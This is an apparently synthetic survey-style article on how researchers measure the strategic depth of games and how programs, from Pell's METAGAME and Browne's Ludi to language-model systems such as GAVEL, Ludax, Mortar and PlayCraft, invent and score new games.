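The length of the chain also depends on how the budgets are spaced. With only the seven programs in the table, the longest chain in Ash has four programs, because no stronger program beats the 800-simulation program 60% of the time. In Birch all seven form a chain, so Birch is now deeper by both methods. Anyone comparing invented games this way should at least report the whole curve.

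### Comparing different kinds of programs

While the skill trace varies the budget of one program, a **relative algorithm performance profile** compares several programs that work in different ways, on the theory that a good game separates good players from bad ones. *General Video Game Evaluation Using Relative Algorithm Performance Profiles* (Nielsen, Barros and colleagues, 2015) applied this method to simple arcade games written in a video game description language. The seven programs included MCTS, one that moved at random, one that did nothing, and Explorer, which favors new places.

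The programs played 18 games designed by people, mostly versions of arcade classics such as Pac-Man and Frogger. They also played 146 mutated games, made by randomly changing some of the rules of designed games, and 65 games with random rules. Four of the programs had the following win rates.

| Program | Designed games | Mutated games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explorer | 44.7% | 30.6% | 25.7% |
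| MCTS | 24.9% | 15.1% | 27.7% |
| Random moves | 5.6% | 10.8% | 21.1% |
| Doing nothing | 5.6% | 9.6% | 18.5% |

Explorer beat a player that does nothing by 39 percentage points in the designed games, 21 in the mutated ones and 7 in the random ones, which fits the theory. However, Nielsen and colleagues built Explorer specifically for the arcade-style games in this collection. With MCTS as the strong player instead, the gaps are 19, 6 and 9 points, so the designed games still have the largest gap, but the mutated games look worse than the random ones.

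The selection of games also favored the theory. Nielsen and colleagues left out two designed games because all the programs scored about the same in them or only one could score at all. Under the theory, similar scores are a sign of a bad game. The researchers also discarded 54 mutated and 335 random games because no program could score or the simulation ran too slowly. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a profile can be used to distinguish designed games from random ones, which is an easy test, but it provides no evidence that a profile can be used to distinguish deep games from good ones.

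Even so, the method is easy to automate. *Towards generating arcade game rules with VGDL* (2015), by the same researchers, used it to guide an evolutionary search for new games. Later systems that invent games, such as GAVEL, Mortar and PlayCraft, use similar measures.

### Counting what a player has to know

One can also try to measure knowledge instead of computation. *Measuring strategic depth in games using hierarchical knowledge bases* (2017) uses a program that takes records of people playing and extracts a set of rules that reproduces their actions in each situation. General rules come first, followed by more specific rules for the exceptions. In a simple platform game, the rules might be "run right", then "if there is a pit ahead, jump", then "if there is a pit ahead and a bird above it, wait". The more rules a game needs, and the more conditions they contain, the higher its score.

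Apeldoorn (2023), in *Comprehensible Knowledge Base Extraction for Learning Agents*, describes this as a measure of the depth players experience, based on what a person has to know to play well. It could therefore give a low score to a game that requires a lot of calculation but little knowledge. In the original test, the scores agreed closely with a survey of players, but the test covered only three arcade games, and a random ordering of three games would match the players' ranking one time in six.

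The measure also assumes that the recorded players play well and consistently. Someone who changes their mind at random can leave a long list of exceptions that reflects no skill. Conversely, a finished set of rules omits what the player learned along the way. Koster points out that a classic form of learning is to rely on a rule of thumb for a while and then have to abandon it.

Browne suggests a related measure that needs no human records. A program can play against itself to learn useful local patterns of pieces, such as the shape that completes a threatened connection. The number and complexity of these patterns may indicate how much strategy a game has. He acknowledges that local patterns miss strategies that involve the whole board.

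### Learning over repeated attempts

Practice is the resource closest to what people mean by studying a game. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measures how AI agents improve with practice in 20 new text games with hidden and often counterintuitive rules. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but hard work doesn't. Agents play the five hardest games ten times each and the others five times each.

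**Learning gain** is the average score in the last few attempts minus the average in the first few, using two attempts at each end for the five-attempt games and three for the others. **Learning slope** is the slope of the straight line that best fits all the scores. If an agent scores 20, 30, 50, 60 and 65, its learning gain is 62.5 − 25, or 37.5, and its learning slope is 12 points per attempt.

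Li and colleagues designed these numbers to compare learners. The numbers can't simply double as scores for games, because they vary with the model and its access to memory even when the games stay the same. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score of the 11 models compared, at 61.0, but Qwen 3.8 Max had the largest gain, at 25.2 points against Claude's 23.0. Kimi K3 gained 16.9 points when it could reread complete records of its earlier attempts, but only 0.3 when it started each attempt with no memory.

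One could instead keep the learner fixed and change the game. Togelius and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a similar learnability score long before language models. But five or ten attempts cover only the beginning of the learning curve. A learner that improves quickly over five attempts may master the game on the sixth, so a test of depth would have to run until improvement stopped.

### Whose curve is it?

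Each of these curves depends on both the game and the player, and either can make it flat. Nelson (2016), in *How difficult is the GVG-AI competition?*, ran a standard MCTS program on 62 arcade games, repeatedly doubling its budget from 1 to 1,024 simulations per move. Its overall win rate leveled off at about 26% after 256 simulations. Extra search made a real difference in only about a dozen games, and in more than half of the games the program rarely won at any budget. Nelson concludes that plain MCTS may be a poor test for game-inventing systems to use, since they would reject many deep games that it can't play.

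The program improved in ways that were mostly not reflected in its win rate. With the larger budgets, it avoided being killed in most games but ran out of time before reaching the goal, which usually counts as a loss. If every game it didn't lose within the time limit counts as a success, it succeeded in 78% of games. The shape of the curve therefore depends on how success is defined and on who is playing.

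Althoefer's data show the opposite error, where a trivial game looks deep. In his Double-Step-Race, each player has one stone on a separate track and moves it one or two squares per turn, and the first to reach the end wins. Anyone can see that the best strategy is always to move two squares, but pure Monte Carlo search has trouble finding it. On a track of 33 squares, the Elo gaps over eight doublings, from 1 to 256 random games per move, add up to about 880 points, or 12 levels at a 60% threshold. The same calculation for Clobber on a small board gives only about 370 points, or 5 levels, even though Clobber is a strategy game that people play in tournaments.

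The usual defense is to use several kinds of players. In *Game Complexity vs Strategic Depth*, Stephenson, Perez-Liebana and colleagues accept that depth depends largely on who is playing. They suggest testing a set of benchmark games with several agents and measures, and trusting the results more where they broadly agree. Browne thinks the programs needn't suit the game particularly well. In the forum thread *Game AI Applications for Historical Games Research, 11-14 April 2022, Maastricht* (Piette, 2022), he notes that the skill trace seems to work for chess, although other search methods usually play chess better than MCTS. He attributes this to the trace depending on how much each version of the program improves on the last, and much less on how strong any of them is.

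A mixed collection of players helps a good deal if researchers take the best result any player achieves with each amount of computation, instead of the average. Adding a program that always moves two squares would immediately show that the race is shallow, because the program plays perfectly with almost no computation. Adding a better planner might show that results improve with more computation in some of the arcade games where MCTS failed. This method is also closer to the original idea of d, since Lantz and colleagues' curve runs through the best strategies available, whichever player finds them.

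A collection of strategies can only include those that a person or program has found. People played Nim without a general solution until the mathematician Charles Bouton published one in 1901, and a newly invented game has had much less scrutiny. Agreement between players is also weaker evidence if the players are alike. None of Nielsen and colleagues' seven programs learned from one game to the next, so they could all miss the depth of a game that takes practice.

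Programs and people also find different things difficult, which is a problem for these tests. Browne prefers programs that play slightly better than an average person and make moves a person might make, because he thinks superhuman programs could bias the results. Koster's example is the card game Set, in which players race to spot three cards whose color, shape, number and shading are each either all the same or all different. Twelve cards contain only 220 groups of three, so a computer can check them all immediately and has almost nothing left to learn. People find some kinds of match easier to see than others, so a player can take sets that leave opponents with the harder kinds. Adding more programs to the test won't reveal this skill unless some of them have the same trouble spotting matches as people do.

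## How did programs invent games before language models?

Programs were writing new games by 1992, long before researchers proposed most of these measures of depth. Barney Pell, then at the University of Cambridge, wanted the games to test game-playing programs. Pell (1992) argues in *METAGAME* that a chess program may owe its wins to the people who analyzed chess for it. He proposed a tournament in which programs would receive the rules of unfamiliar games and play each other with no human help. He wrote a public generator to supply the games, so that everyone would know what kind of game to expect but nobody could prepare for a particular one.

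The generator in *METAGAME in Symmetric Chess-Like Games* (Pell, 1992) follows a grammar, which lists the options for each part of a game, and picks at random wherever there is a choice. For example, it gives a piece a leap straight to a square, like a chess knight's, with probability 0.4, a slide through empty squares, like a rook's, with probability 0.4, or a hop over other pieces with probability 0.2. It also chooses the board size, the ways of capturing and promoting, and the goal. The grammar covers checkers and most of chess and shogi, though Pell found castling too peculiar to fit in. The generator writes the rules from White's side only and mirrors them for Black, which makes a fair game more likely. It avoids a few absurdities, such as a goal of moving a piece to a square where it already stands, but it doesn't check that anyone can win.

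Pell named one of the generated games turncoat-chess. It has a 5×5 board and pieces called slugs, termites and fireflies, and a player wins by having no legal move at the start of a turn. Termites and fireflies join the other side when they promote. Both players therefore try to get rid of their own pieces by capturing them or promoting them into the enemy's army, and a good way to stop an opponent is to hand over several slugs, which barely move. Pell worked this out in 20 minutes, without having played the game, and concluded that it "could prove to be interesting". The generator could not assess whether a game was interesting. Pell thought that a program able to declare a game uninteresting would show real intelligence, and he left that problem to others.

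### Scoring a game by learning it

Togelius and Schmidhuber made an early attempt to have a program invent games in 2008. They evolved simple one-player games, somewhat like Pac-Man, in which the player moves around a grid among colored objects. The rules set how each color moves and what happens in a collision. Togelius explains that a program can store such rules as a list of whole numbers and mutate them, but that deciding which of the resulting games are better is much trickier. They judged the games by learnability, which Togelius (2008) considered his main innovation.

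For each set of rules, a second evolutionary process trained a small neural network to play the game. The game's score depended on how well the network ended up playing, and was low if a player moving at random could already win. The idea drew on Koster's view that the fun of a game is mostly the pleasure of learning it, and on Schmidhuber's theory that curiosity draws us to things we are still getting better at predicting. On both views, a game is dull if there is nothing to learn or if nobody can learn it.

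Koster was delighted by the work but points out in *Researchers work on procedural fun* that the games with the highest scores were the easiest to win, while the fun ones should lie somewhere between easy and impossible. The scoring rule favors easy games. Suppose the network wins every round of one game after ten generations of training, while in a second game it wins 70% after ten generations and is still improving. The first game gets the higher score, although the second has more left to learn. The rule tests whether a game can be learned at all, which a measure of depth also needs to do, but it doesn't reward a game for taking a long time to learn.

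### Ludi

Cameron Browne, who later devised the skill trace, went further with a program called Ludi, which invented its games in 2007 and was the subject of his doctoral thesis. In *Brief interview with Dr Cameron Browne* (Nathan, 2018), he said the main technical hurdle was measuring whether a new game might interest people, because players can usually say whether they like a game but not always why.

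Ludi stores each game as a tree of rule elements. The main branches are the players, the board and the conditions that end the game, and these divide into smaller parts. In plain words, the tree for tic-tac-toe in the slides for Browne's *Evolutionary Game Design* looks like this:

```
Tic-tac-toe
├── Who plays: White, Black
├── Board
│   ├── cells: squares
│   ├── outline: a square
│   └── dimensions: 3 by 3
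└── Ending: either side wins with 3 in a row
```

Ludi makes a new game by swapping branches between two parent games, so a child might get its hexagonal cells from one parent and its board size from the other. It then mutates some details, for example by changing a 3 to a 4 or "win" to "lose". The child is a tree in the same language, so the same general game-playing program can play it.

Ludi began with 79 existing games and bred 1,389 valid new ones. It tested each by playing against itself and threw out those with serious flaws, which left 19, or about 1.4%. Browne later explained that checking whether a game is fair, usually produces a winner and lasts a reasonable time gets rid of bad rules quickly, but these checks are a poor measure of quality. His example was four possible versions of the rules of Mu Torere. One fails on length, one on fairness and one on decisiveness, so the checks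 are enough to pick the fourth, but they can't rank Ludi's 19 remaining games, which all pass.

*Cameron Browne's "Automatic generation and evaluation of recombination games"* (Nathan, 2018) describes how Browne used people's preferences to build a score for games. Volunteers compared the 79 original games in pairs, playing both and saying which they preferred. Ludi played the same games against itself and recorded 57 measurements of each. Browne kept the 17 that best matched the volunteers' preferences and combined them into a weighted score. Some of these measure the course of play, such as how long a game lasts, how uncertain the result is near the end and how often a single "killer move" swings the game. Others record the type of goal, such as whether players win by grouping their pieces. A measure of how well a game produces interesting puzzles also predicted preferences, but Browne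 dropped it because it took too much computation.

Choosing 17 measurements out of 57 with only 79 games could fit noise. Even if none of the 57 were related to people's tastes, about three would pass the usual 5% test of significance by luck. A better test is to try the score on games that weren't used to fit it, and Browne did this with the 19 new games. Some of the same volunteers played them against the computer and compared them in pairs as before. The volunteers and Ludi both ranked a game called Ndengrod first. Yavalath was second in the volunteers' ranking and fourth in Ludi's.

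A random ordering of the 19 games has only a 1 in 114 chance of putting the volunteers' favorite first and their second choice in the top four. That is good evidence that the score's success with those two games wasn't luck, but it doesn't tell us how well the score ordered the other 17. According to the slides, the score had a "good correlation" with the players' rankings overall. SIGEVO's *Computer designed board game wins 2012 Humies* says that these predictions surprised Browne more than anything else about Ludi. But the test used some of the same people whose tastes had set the weights, so it can't show that the score would work for a different group of players. And since some of the criteria record only the type of goal, the score may have succeeded partly because the weights reflected these people's liking for, say, connection games.

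### Yavalath

In Yavalath, two players take turns placing a stone on a hexagonal board with five cells along each side. Four in a row wins, but three in a row loses. In Ludi's language, the game differs from tic-tac-toe only in the board, the number needed to win and the added three-in-a-row rule.

Because of the extra element, a player can't make a line of four by extending a line of three, since three in a row has already lost. The last stone has to fill a gap. So if White has three of the four cells in a line and an inner cell is empty, Black must take that cell immediately. White can use this to force Black into a bad move.

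Here is part of a board, with White to play:

```
R   W   W   .   .
S     .   .   B   .
T       W   W   .   .
```

Cells are numbered from the left. Each row starts half a cell further to the right, so R3, S3 and T3 also form a straight line. Black has three more stones elsewhere, too far away to matter.

1. White plays R4, threatening to fill R3 and complete a line of four.
2. Black has to block at R3. This is safe for the moment, since Black has only two stones in the line that runs down through S3.
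3. White plays T4, threatening T3.
4. Black can block at T3, but this completes R3, S3 and T3 and loses. If Black plays anywhere else, White takes T3 and wins.

Black was already bound to lose before White's first move, though neither player had more than two stones in a row. To see this, a player has to look ahead through a chain of forced replies, and real games of Yavalath consist largely of such chains.

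The Spanish company nestorgames published Yavalath and Ndengrod in 2009, renaming the latter Pentalath. According to Browne, Yavalath was the first computer-generated board game to reach the market. It won the gold medal at the 2012 Humies, a competition for results of evolutionary computation that rival human work. *Evolutionary Game Design*, Browne's entry for that prize, reports that Yavalath ranked 99th of more than 4,300 abstract games on BoardGameGeek, a large website where players rate games. Only seven of the 200 or so abstract games invented in 2007 had a higher rating. An online tournament in 2011 drew 32 players from a dozen countries, and hobbyists were still reviewing the game in 2018.

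Browne also had evidence that people had overlooked the idea. The designer Dieter Stein had tried a similar game, Quarti, but never found rules that worked. After Yavalath appeared, people designed at least six games around the same principle, in which a player needs N of something but must avoid having fewer (YavaGo is a later descendant). Browne also learned from Ndengrod, in which players capture pieces by surrounding them, as in Go. On a square grid, this requires a special rule to prevent endless recapture, but Ndengrod uses hexagonal cells and works without the rule. Browne hadn't known why, and wrote a paper about it. People moved Ndengrod to a different board so that it could share a set with Yavalath, but later found that it played better on the board Ludi had given it.

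This is good evidence that a program can find a simple rule that people missed, even if a recombination of old rules doesn't count as new. The evidence that Yavalath is deep is much weaker. A high rating shows that people enjoyed the game, but many of them probably played it only a few times. A week-long tournament can't show whether ten years of study would be worthwhile. In *Evolutionary Game Design*, his book about Ludi, Browne (2011) finds "tactical depth" in the forcing moves, but also shows that the first player can force a win unless players add a balancing rule. Computer search works best on chains of forced replies, so the game may be closer to pure calculation than to the mixture of calculation and rules of thumb that Lantz and colleagues look for.

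When Browne later applied his skill trace to 30 games, Yavalath came 14th, just above Connect Four and well below Go, Hex and chess. It also came above draughts, which people have studied seriously for centuries, so the result is only a rough guide. Yavalath would probably meet Loukides's easier standard of a game as interesting as Othello, but nothing in its record suggests that it comes near Go.

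### Testing rule changes with AlphaZero

Ludi's player was a weak guide to how experts would play. AlphaZero, which needs only the rules to teach itself a game, was a much better one. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) used it to test nine changes to the rules of chess. Hassabis and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik were among the authors. People had proposed all nine changes, and AlphaZero only tested them. Kramnik had publicly promoted one, a ban on castling, the move that shelters the king behind its pawns.

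The effect of such a ban is hard to predict by reasoning alone. Exposed kings might encourage attacks, or players might become more cautious because they usually castle before attacking. To find out, Tomašev and colleagues trained a fresh copy of AlphaZero for each version of the rules. Each copy then played itself 10,000 times at one second per move and 1,000 times at one minute per move. They describe this as simulating decades of human play within a day.

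They also estimated how many openings are worth playing. AlphaZero's network gives each legal move a probability before the search begins. If H is the entropy of these probabilities over the first ten moves by each side, measured with natural logarithms, then e^H is the number of equally likely openings that would leave the same uncertainty. For ordinary chess H is 28.58, so the estimate is about 2.6 trillion openings.

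| Rule change | White's score, 1 second | White's score, 1 minute | Plausible openings (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary chess) | 51.8% | 50.8% | 2.6 |
| No castling | 53.3% | 51.3% | 1.0 |
| No castling for ten moves | 51.0% | 50.4% | 1.4 |
| Pawns move only one square | 51.6% | 50.3% | 82,400 |
| Stalemate wins | 53.0% | 51.1% | 4.0 |
| Torpedo: pawns may always move two squares | 56.8% | 54.0% | 1.3 |
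| Semi-torpedo: they may do so from the second or third rank | 53.6% | 50.9% | 54.5 |
| Pawns may step back | 51.1% | 50.1% | 107 |
| Pawns may step sideways | 52.8% | 50.5% | 685 |
| Players may capture their own pieces | 52.6% | 50.8% | 1.4 |

The ban on castling led to fewer draws, so it seems to have helped attacking play more than cautious play. Torpedo, semi-torpedo and the stalemate rule also reduced draws. These four changes gave White the largest advantages, which suggests that a designer who wants fewer draws may have to accept a less balanced game. Each version was tested on only 1,000 games at one minute per move, so differences of less than a point in White's score could be chance, but torpedo's three-point increase is too large to be.

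AlphaZero used most of the new moves often. Pawns stepped sideways in 99.6% of the games where the rules allowed it, and torpedo moves appeared in 94%. It captured its own pieces in about half of the games that permitted it, usually to clear a pawn out of the way. Counting how often a strong program uses a new rule is a useful check on any invented game, because a rule it hardly ever uses would add little to play. Small rule changes could also overturn existing chess knowledge. In a small sample of games with sideways pawns, AlphaZero won every time against the Chigorin Defence, an opening that is playable in ordinary chess.

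Tomašev and colleagues treat a large number of plausible openings as a sign of variety, but it is a poor sign of depth. In the coin-toss game on the Go board, all moves are equally good, so a well-trained network would have no basis for favoring any of them and the count would be enormous. A network that had learned a game badly might also spread its probabilities widely. The researchers assume that their ten copies are about equally strong, which is reasonable for small changes to chess but would be doubtful for ten unrelated games. A better test could use the same training runs. Researchers could save copies of the program at intervals and have them play each other to measure the range of skill levels under each version of the rules.

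AlphaZero's results may not predict how humans play, and Tomašev and colleagues say that people will have to test this. There is a little evidence from chess without castling. The grandmasters Luke McShane and Gawain Jones played a match under that rule in London in December 2019, and in a tournament in Chennai a month later, 89% of the games had a winner. That fits AlphaZero's results, but the players had almost no experience of the new rules, and people who are still learning a game make more of the mistakes that decide it.

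## What have language models added to game invention?

Ludi made new games by swapping parts of old ones without checking whether the parts belonged together, and almost all the new games had serious flaws. A language model trained on code can propose changes that fit the rest of the rules, because it has learned which rules tend to go together. A separate method is still needed to judge whether the resulting game is good.

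*GAVEL* (Todd, Piette and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for this work. Its system edits rules written in the game description language of Ludii, the successor to Ludi. The language puts each part of a game in its own brackets, so `(board (square 10))` means a board ten squares wide. To train the model, CodeLlama-13b, the researchers hid one bracketed part of a game at a time and had the model restore it from the surrounding text. They replaced the names of games and pieces with neutral labels so that the model had to rely on the rules. The 574 training games gave 49,968 of these exercises. The model is small by current standards and took about 40 hours to train on one graphics card.

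GAVEL makes a new game by deleting a random part of an existing one and having the model fill the gap. A model that had memorized the game would put the old part back, so the researchers started from 14 games they had kept out of the training data.

A **quality-diversity search** then selects which games to keep. It stores the best example found of each kind, whereas an ordinary evolutionary search can fill up with variations on one successful game. GAVEL's archive is a 40 by 40 grid. Ludii describes every game by 510 properties, such as whether the two sides have different pieces or goals, and a statistical method reduces these to the two coordinates of a cell. A new game enters the archive if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the game already there. The two coordinates capture only about 28% of the variation between games, so two quite different games can land in the same cell,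 and GAVEL keeps only one of them.

### How GAVEL scores a game

GAVEL gives a game −3 if it doesn't compile and −2 if nobody can play it. It then plays each remaining game 100 times with random moves. The score is −1 if the two sides' win rates differ by more than half, or if fewer than half of the positions offer a choice of moves. These quick checks limit the slower tests to promising games.

For the remaining games, two copies of an MCTS program play each other ten times, with a quarter of a second per move. GAVEL stops any game after 50 moves per player and calls it a draw. It then calculates six numbers between 0 and 1:

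- **Balance** is higher when the two sides win about equally often.
- **Decisiveness** is the share of games that don't end in a draw.
- **Completion** is the share of games that reach an end.
- **Agency** is the share of turns on which the player has more than one legal move.
- **Coverage** is the share of the board's spaces that a piece occupies at some point.
- **Strategic depth** is the share of ten further games that the MCTS program wins against a player moving at random.

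The final score is the harmonic mean of the six:

F = 6 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + 1/x₃ + 1/x₄ + 1/x₅ + 1/x₆)

A single bad result lowers this mean much more than it lowers an ordinary average. If five of the numbers are 1 and the sixth is 0.1, the score is 0.4, while the ordinary average would be 0.85. Any number below 0.01 counts as 0.01, so that one failure doesn't reduce the score to zero.

The name "strategic depth" overstates what the last item measures. Beating a random player shows that a game has at least one level of skill, but not how many more it has. Nim, for example, would score nearly full marks even though a simple rule is enough to play it perfectly.

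Go would score badly because of GAVEL's limit on moves. A full-size game usually takes about 100 moves per player or more, so GAVEL would stop all ten games and count them as draws. Decisiveness and completion would both be 0.01, so Go would score about 0.03 even with perfect marks for everything else. Todd and colleagues accept that the limit excludes many interesting games, but say they need it to keep the computation manageable. With this limit, the search would discard a game as long as Go even if the model proposed one.

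### What GAVEL found

In each run, GAVEL made 4,500 new games over about two days. The researchers compared it with the same model making single changes to the 14 starting games, and with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which received all 14 as examples and had to modify one of them. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Method | Cells with a game scoring above 0.5 | Of these, cells with no existing Ludii game |
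|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 106.7 | 21.7 |
| Same model, no search | 83.0 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4o | 80.7 | 15.3 |

GAVEL's search filled about 30% more cells than either alternative, a real but modest gain. Most of what it achieved could have been achieved by making a single change to a known game. Its lead in new cells could be due to chance, since three runs are too few to tell.

People who knew Ludii's collection well then tried some of the high-scoring games. They found YavaGo the most notable. It is a descendant of Yavalath in which five in a row wins, four in a row loses, and players can capture stones by surrounding them, as in Go. A stone that blocks a line in Yavalath stays there for the rest of the game, but in YavaGo the opponent may be able to capture it and reopen the line. Todd and colleagues show a game between two programs in which Black captures several stones and makes a threat. White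 plays the only defense, and Black's next move removes that defense and creates a second threat.

That is decent evidence that the borrowed rules work together to create new tactics, but it doesn't show how much there is to learn. The evaluators tested the games quickly, and the researchers left a larger study with players for later. The other two games they single out also combine or modify existing games. One is the connection game Havannah with a restriction, taken from the game Tabu Y, on where players may place pieces. The other changes Breakthrough, a race between two armies of pawns, so that pieces can move only by hopping over one another.

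GAVEL often added rules that had no effect. For example, the model might include dice in a game's equipment without writing any rule for rolling them, so the game would play as before. Becker, de Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *Boardwalk*, call these unused parts "introns", after the stretches of a gene that don't code for protein. An unused die might even cause the archive to classify an old game as a new kind, since it sorts games partly by what their rules contain.

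Counting how often a strong program uses each rule, as the researchers did for AlphaZero's chess variants, would expose the problem, but Ludii could not report which rules had come into effect during a game. Todd and colleagues also hesitate to penalize unused parts, because a later change might add the missing rule that makes useless dice part of an interesting game.

### Games written from a prompt

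By 2025, language models could write working board games without special training. *Ludax* (Todd, Padula and colleagues, 2025) introduced a game description language that runs on graphics processors, and used it to compare 100 random games with 100 games from each of two language models. The random games were made by picking at random among the options the language's grammar allowed at each point. The models received the grammar, ten existing games as examples and, to make the results more varied, a nonsensical title such as "Outstanding Rainbow Spaniel".

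The researchers scored the games much as GAVEL does, except that they measured "strategic depth" by comparing two MCTS programs, one with 100 simulations per move and one with 50. They called a game potentially interesting if its overall score was above 0.4.

| Source of games | Playable | Potentially interesting | Median score | Median "strategic depth" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten existing games | 100% | 100% | 0.69 | 0.66 |
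| Random rules | 4% | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95% | 83% | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 17B | 82% | 42% | 0.49 | 0.68 |

The first column is strong evidence that these models can put a game together. The other columns are much weaker evidence of quality. Tic-tac-toe is one of the ten existing games, so it must have passed as potentially interesting too. The playable games from Llama, the weaker model, have a slightly higher median depth than a set that includes Hex and English draughts, which makes it doubtful that the number measures anything like depth. Todd and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. They didn't check how much the games differed from one another, and they note that programs with so little search often miss good moves.

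Ludax's speed may matter more than these games. In tests on ten games, it ran 3 to 450 times as fast as Ludii in the setup that suits learning programs. The researchers also trained AlphaZero-style programs to play Hex and Connect Four, and each run took about an hour on four processors. They saved 40 copies of the program during training and had them play each other to get Elo ratings. They wanted to show that programs can learn in Ludax, but the range of such ratings would also give a new game's playing-level complexity.

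Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated games on a larger scale in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*. They asked OpenAI's o1 for 1,000 new two-player games so that they could test models on games that couldn't have been in the models' training data. For each game, o1 wrote a rulebook and then a Python program to run it. Programming a game from its rules was hard for language models at the time. When Becker and colleagues gave three models the rules of 12 existing board games to program, only 39% of the programs were free of errors.

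Verma and colleagues trained a program on each game through self-play and saved four versions of it. They removed games that crashed, took too long or needed too much computation. They also required one saved version to beat another more than 80% of the time, so that the loser could serve as a clearly beatable opponent. Only 126 of the 1,000 games passed. When GPT-4o wrote the games, only 10 of 1,000 passed, and 8 of those were nearly identical variants of tic-tac-toe.

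This looks like a large improvement from one model to the next, but the filters mostly test whether a game works. Combat games fell from 31% of the collection to 9%, and games about choosing and manipulating numbers rose from 20% to 37%, probably because number games are easier to program. Meeting the 80% requirement may not show that skill matters either. The researchers appear to have played six matches between each pair of versions. If so, a coin-toss game would pass about 77% of the time, because only one of the six pairs would need to split its matches 5–1 or 6–0.

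Isolation, one of the surviving games, shows that a game can survive with little depth. Two players take turns claiming squares in a row of 13, and nobody may claim a square next to one that either player has claimed. Whoever leaves the opponent without a move wins. Players have nothing left to learn once they know that the first player can always win by claiming the middle square and then copying each of the opponent's moves on the other side of it. The copied move is always legal because the middle square keeps the two sides apart.

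The models still played the collection's games poorly. o1 won only 36% of its matches on games it had written, and models without step-by-step reasoning, such as GPT-4o, won 7% to 10%. As with Nim, though, these losses don't show that a game is deep, because a model may have missed the trick.

Newer models are much better players. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 50 new card games with betting. GPT-6 Astra ranked first, though its lead over the next three could be chance. In 27 games that could be solved exactly, the frontier models did about as well as perfect play guarantees. That makes such models plausible testers for simple new games. The rules, however, came from a random generator with a fixed list of options, much like Pell's in 1992. It produced 12,351 candidates, of which 2,000 passed the checks. Researchers who only need a steady supply of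 unfamiliar games can still generate them without a language model.

### Rewarding games that rank players

*MORTAR* (Nasir, Li and colleagues, 2026) moved the search from whole board games to the mechanics of simple video games. A mechanic is a single rule of interaction, such as summoning an ally or pulling an object with a magnet. The system stores each mechanic as a Python function in an archive sorted by type and complexity, and uses GPT-4o-mini to modify and combine them. Because the mechanics are written in Python, the system doesn't need a game description language, and the model can write any rule it can program.

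A mechanic has no value on its own, so Mortar tests it by building games around it. A tree search starts from the new mechanic and adds others one at a time. For each combination, the language model writes the remaining code, including the condition for winning and a map. Five programs then play the game. Three use MCTS with 100,000, 10,000 and 1,000 simulations, the fourth moves at random and the fifth does nothing. If the game rewards skill, their win rates should fall in that order.

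Nasir and colleagues measure this with Kendall's tau, a standard way to compare two rankings:

τ = (C − D) / (p(p − 1)/2)

Here p is the number of players, C is the number of pairs that finish in the expected order, and D is the number that finish in the opposite order. Five players make ten pairs. In AllyCraft, one of Mortar's games, only the random player and the one that did nothing finished in the opposite order, so τ is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. Another, TreasureHunt, scored 0.4, which corresponds to seven pairs in the expected order and three in the opposite order.

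Tau is a sensible way to reject games in which skill doesn't help, but it can't rank the rest because it ignores the size of the gaps between players. A game gets a perfect 1 whether each player wins one percentage point more often than the next or far more often.

Mortar also estimates how much each mechanic contributed to a game's score. It uses a version of the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the participants. The Shapley value of a mechanic is the average amount it raises τ when it is added, taken over every possible order of adding the mechanics. Testing every combination would take too long, so Mortar uses only the combinations its tree search has tried and counts all others as zero.

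Mortar's method is biased in favor of whatever mechanic it is testing. It averages the mechanic's share of each game's score over all the games in the search tree that contain it, apart from the starting point. Every game in the tree contains the new mechanic, so combinations without it always count as zero. Suppose the new mechanic, A, scores 0.2 alone and 0.8 with mechanic B, and the search never tries B alone. A adds 0.2 if it joins first and 0.8 if it joins second, because B alone counts as zero. A's share is the average, 0.5, and B gets the remaining 0.3. But if B would really have scored 0.6 alone, the correct shares are 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B.

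In experiments repeated five times, the tree search gave mechanics an average credit of 0.20. The average fell to 0.13 when the language model chose which mechanics to combine, and to 0.06 when the choices were random. So the model's judgement of what would work together was useful, but trying the combinations was better. Always choosing the mechanics with the highest credit did almost as well as the tree search, at 0.18. Only about 17% of the games that Mortar built worked. A study with ten human players partly supported Mortar's score.

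### Reworking familiar games

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CreativeGame*, have a team of AI agents rework known video games over several versions. In Flappy Bird, the player taps a button to keep a bird in the air and steer it through gaps. In CreativeGame's later versions, a perfect pass through one gate changes the gates ahead, and the player's last failed run leaves an echo that can open new passages. These are real changes to the rules, and a player would have to plan for them. The system rewards each version as follows:

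reward = 0.20 × planned mechanics that appear in the game
+ 0.25 × amount of change in the mechanics
+ 0.20 × novelty compared with an archive of 774 mechanics
+ 0.15 × a language model's rating of creativity
+ 0.10 × how well the program runs
− 0.15 × penalty for purely cosmetic changes
− 0.10 × penalty for breaking basic features

The system halves the reward if the game fails its runtime test. Ma and colleagues gave the model's rating a small weight because such models tend to give 7 out of 10 whatever they are rating. The formula doesn't measure whether players can get better at the game, so a new mechanic that ruins all the strategy could get the same reward as one that creates some. Ma and colleagues haven't checked the system's creativity ratings against human opinion. Of its 71 series of games, 62 stopped at the first version.

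*PlayCraft* (Cheng, November 2026) explicitly aims for games that players get better at with practice. It starts with five versions of classics such as Snake and Pac-Man and five 3D games that a model generated from prompts. An agent running GPT-6.1 Sol, which sees only the screen and uses ordinary controls, plays each game ten times, for up to a minute each time. After every attempt, it writes down what it tried, what confused it and what it learned. A second agent reads these reports and revises the game, aiming for a version in which beginners get 10–30% of an expert's score and intermediate players get 50–70%. This cycle of play and revision runs three times.

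In the original version of Breakout, for example, the player bounces a ball off a paddle, and each brick breaks after one hit. In the final version, a brick needs three hits from below but keeps the damage from each. A hit from the side or top can clear a run of damaged neighboring bricks. Players can therefore damage bricks early and clear them together later. The stronger agents learned to open a column first and then aim the ball through it.

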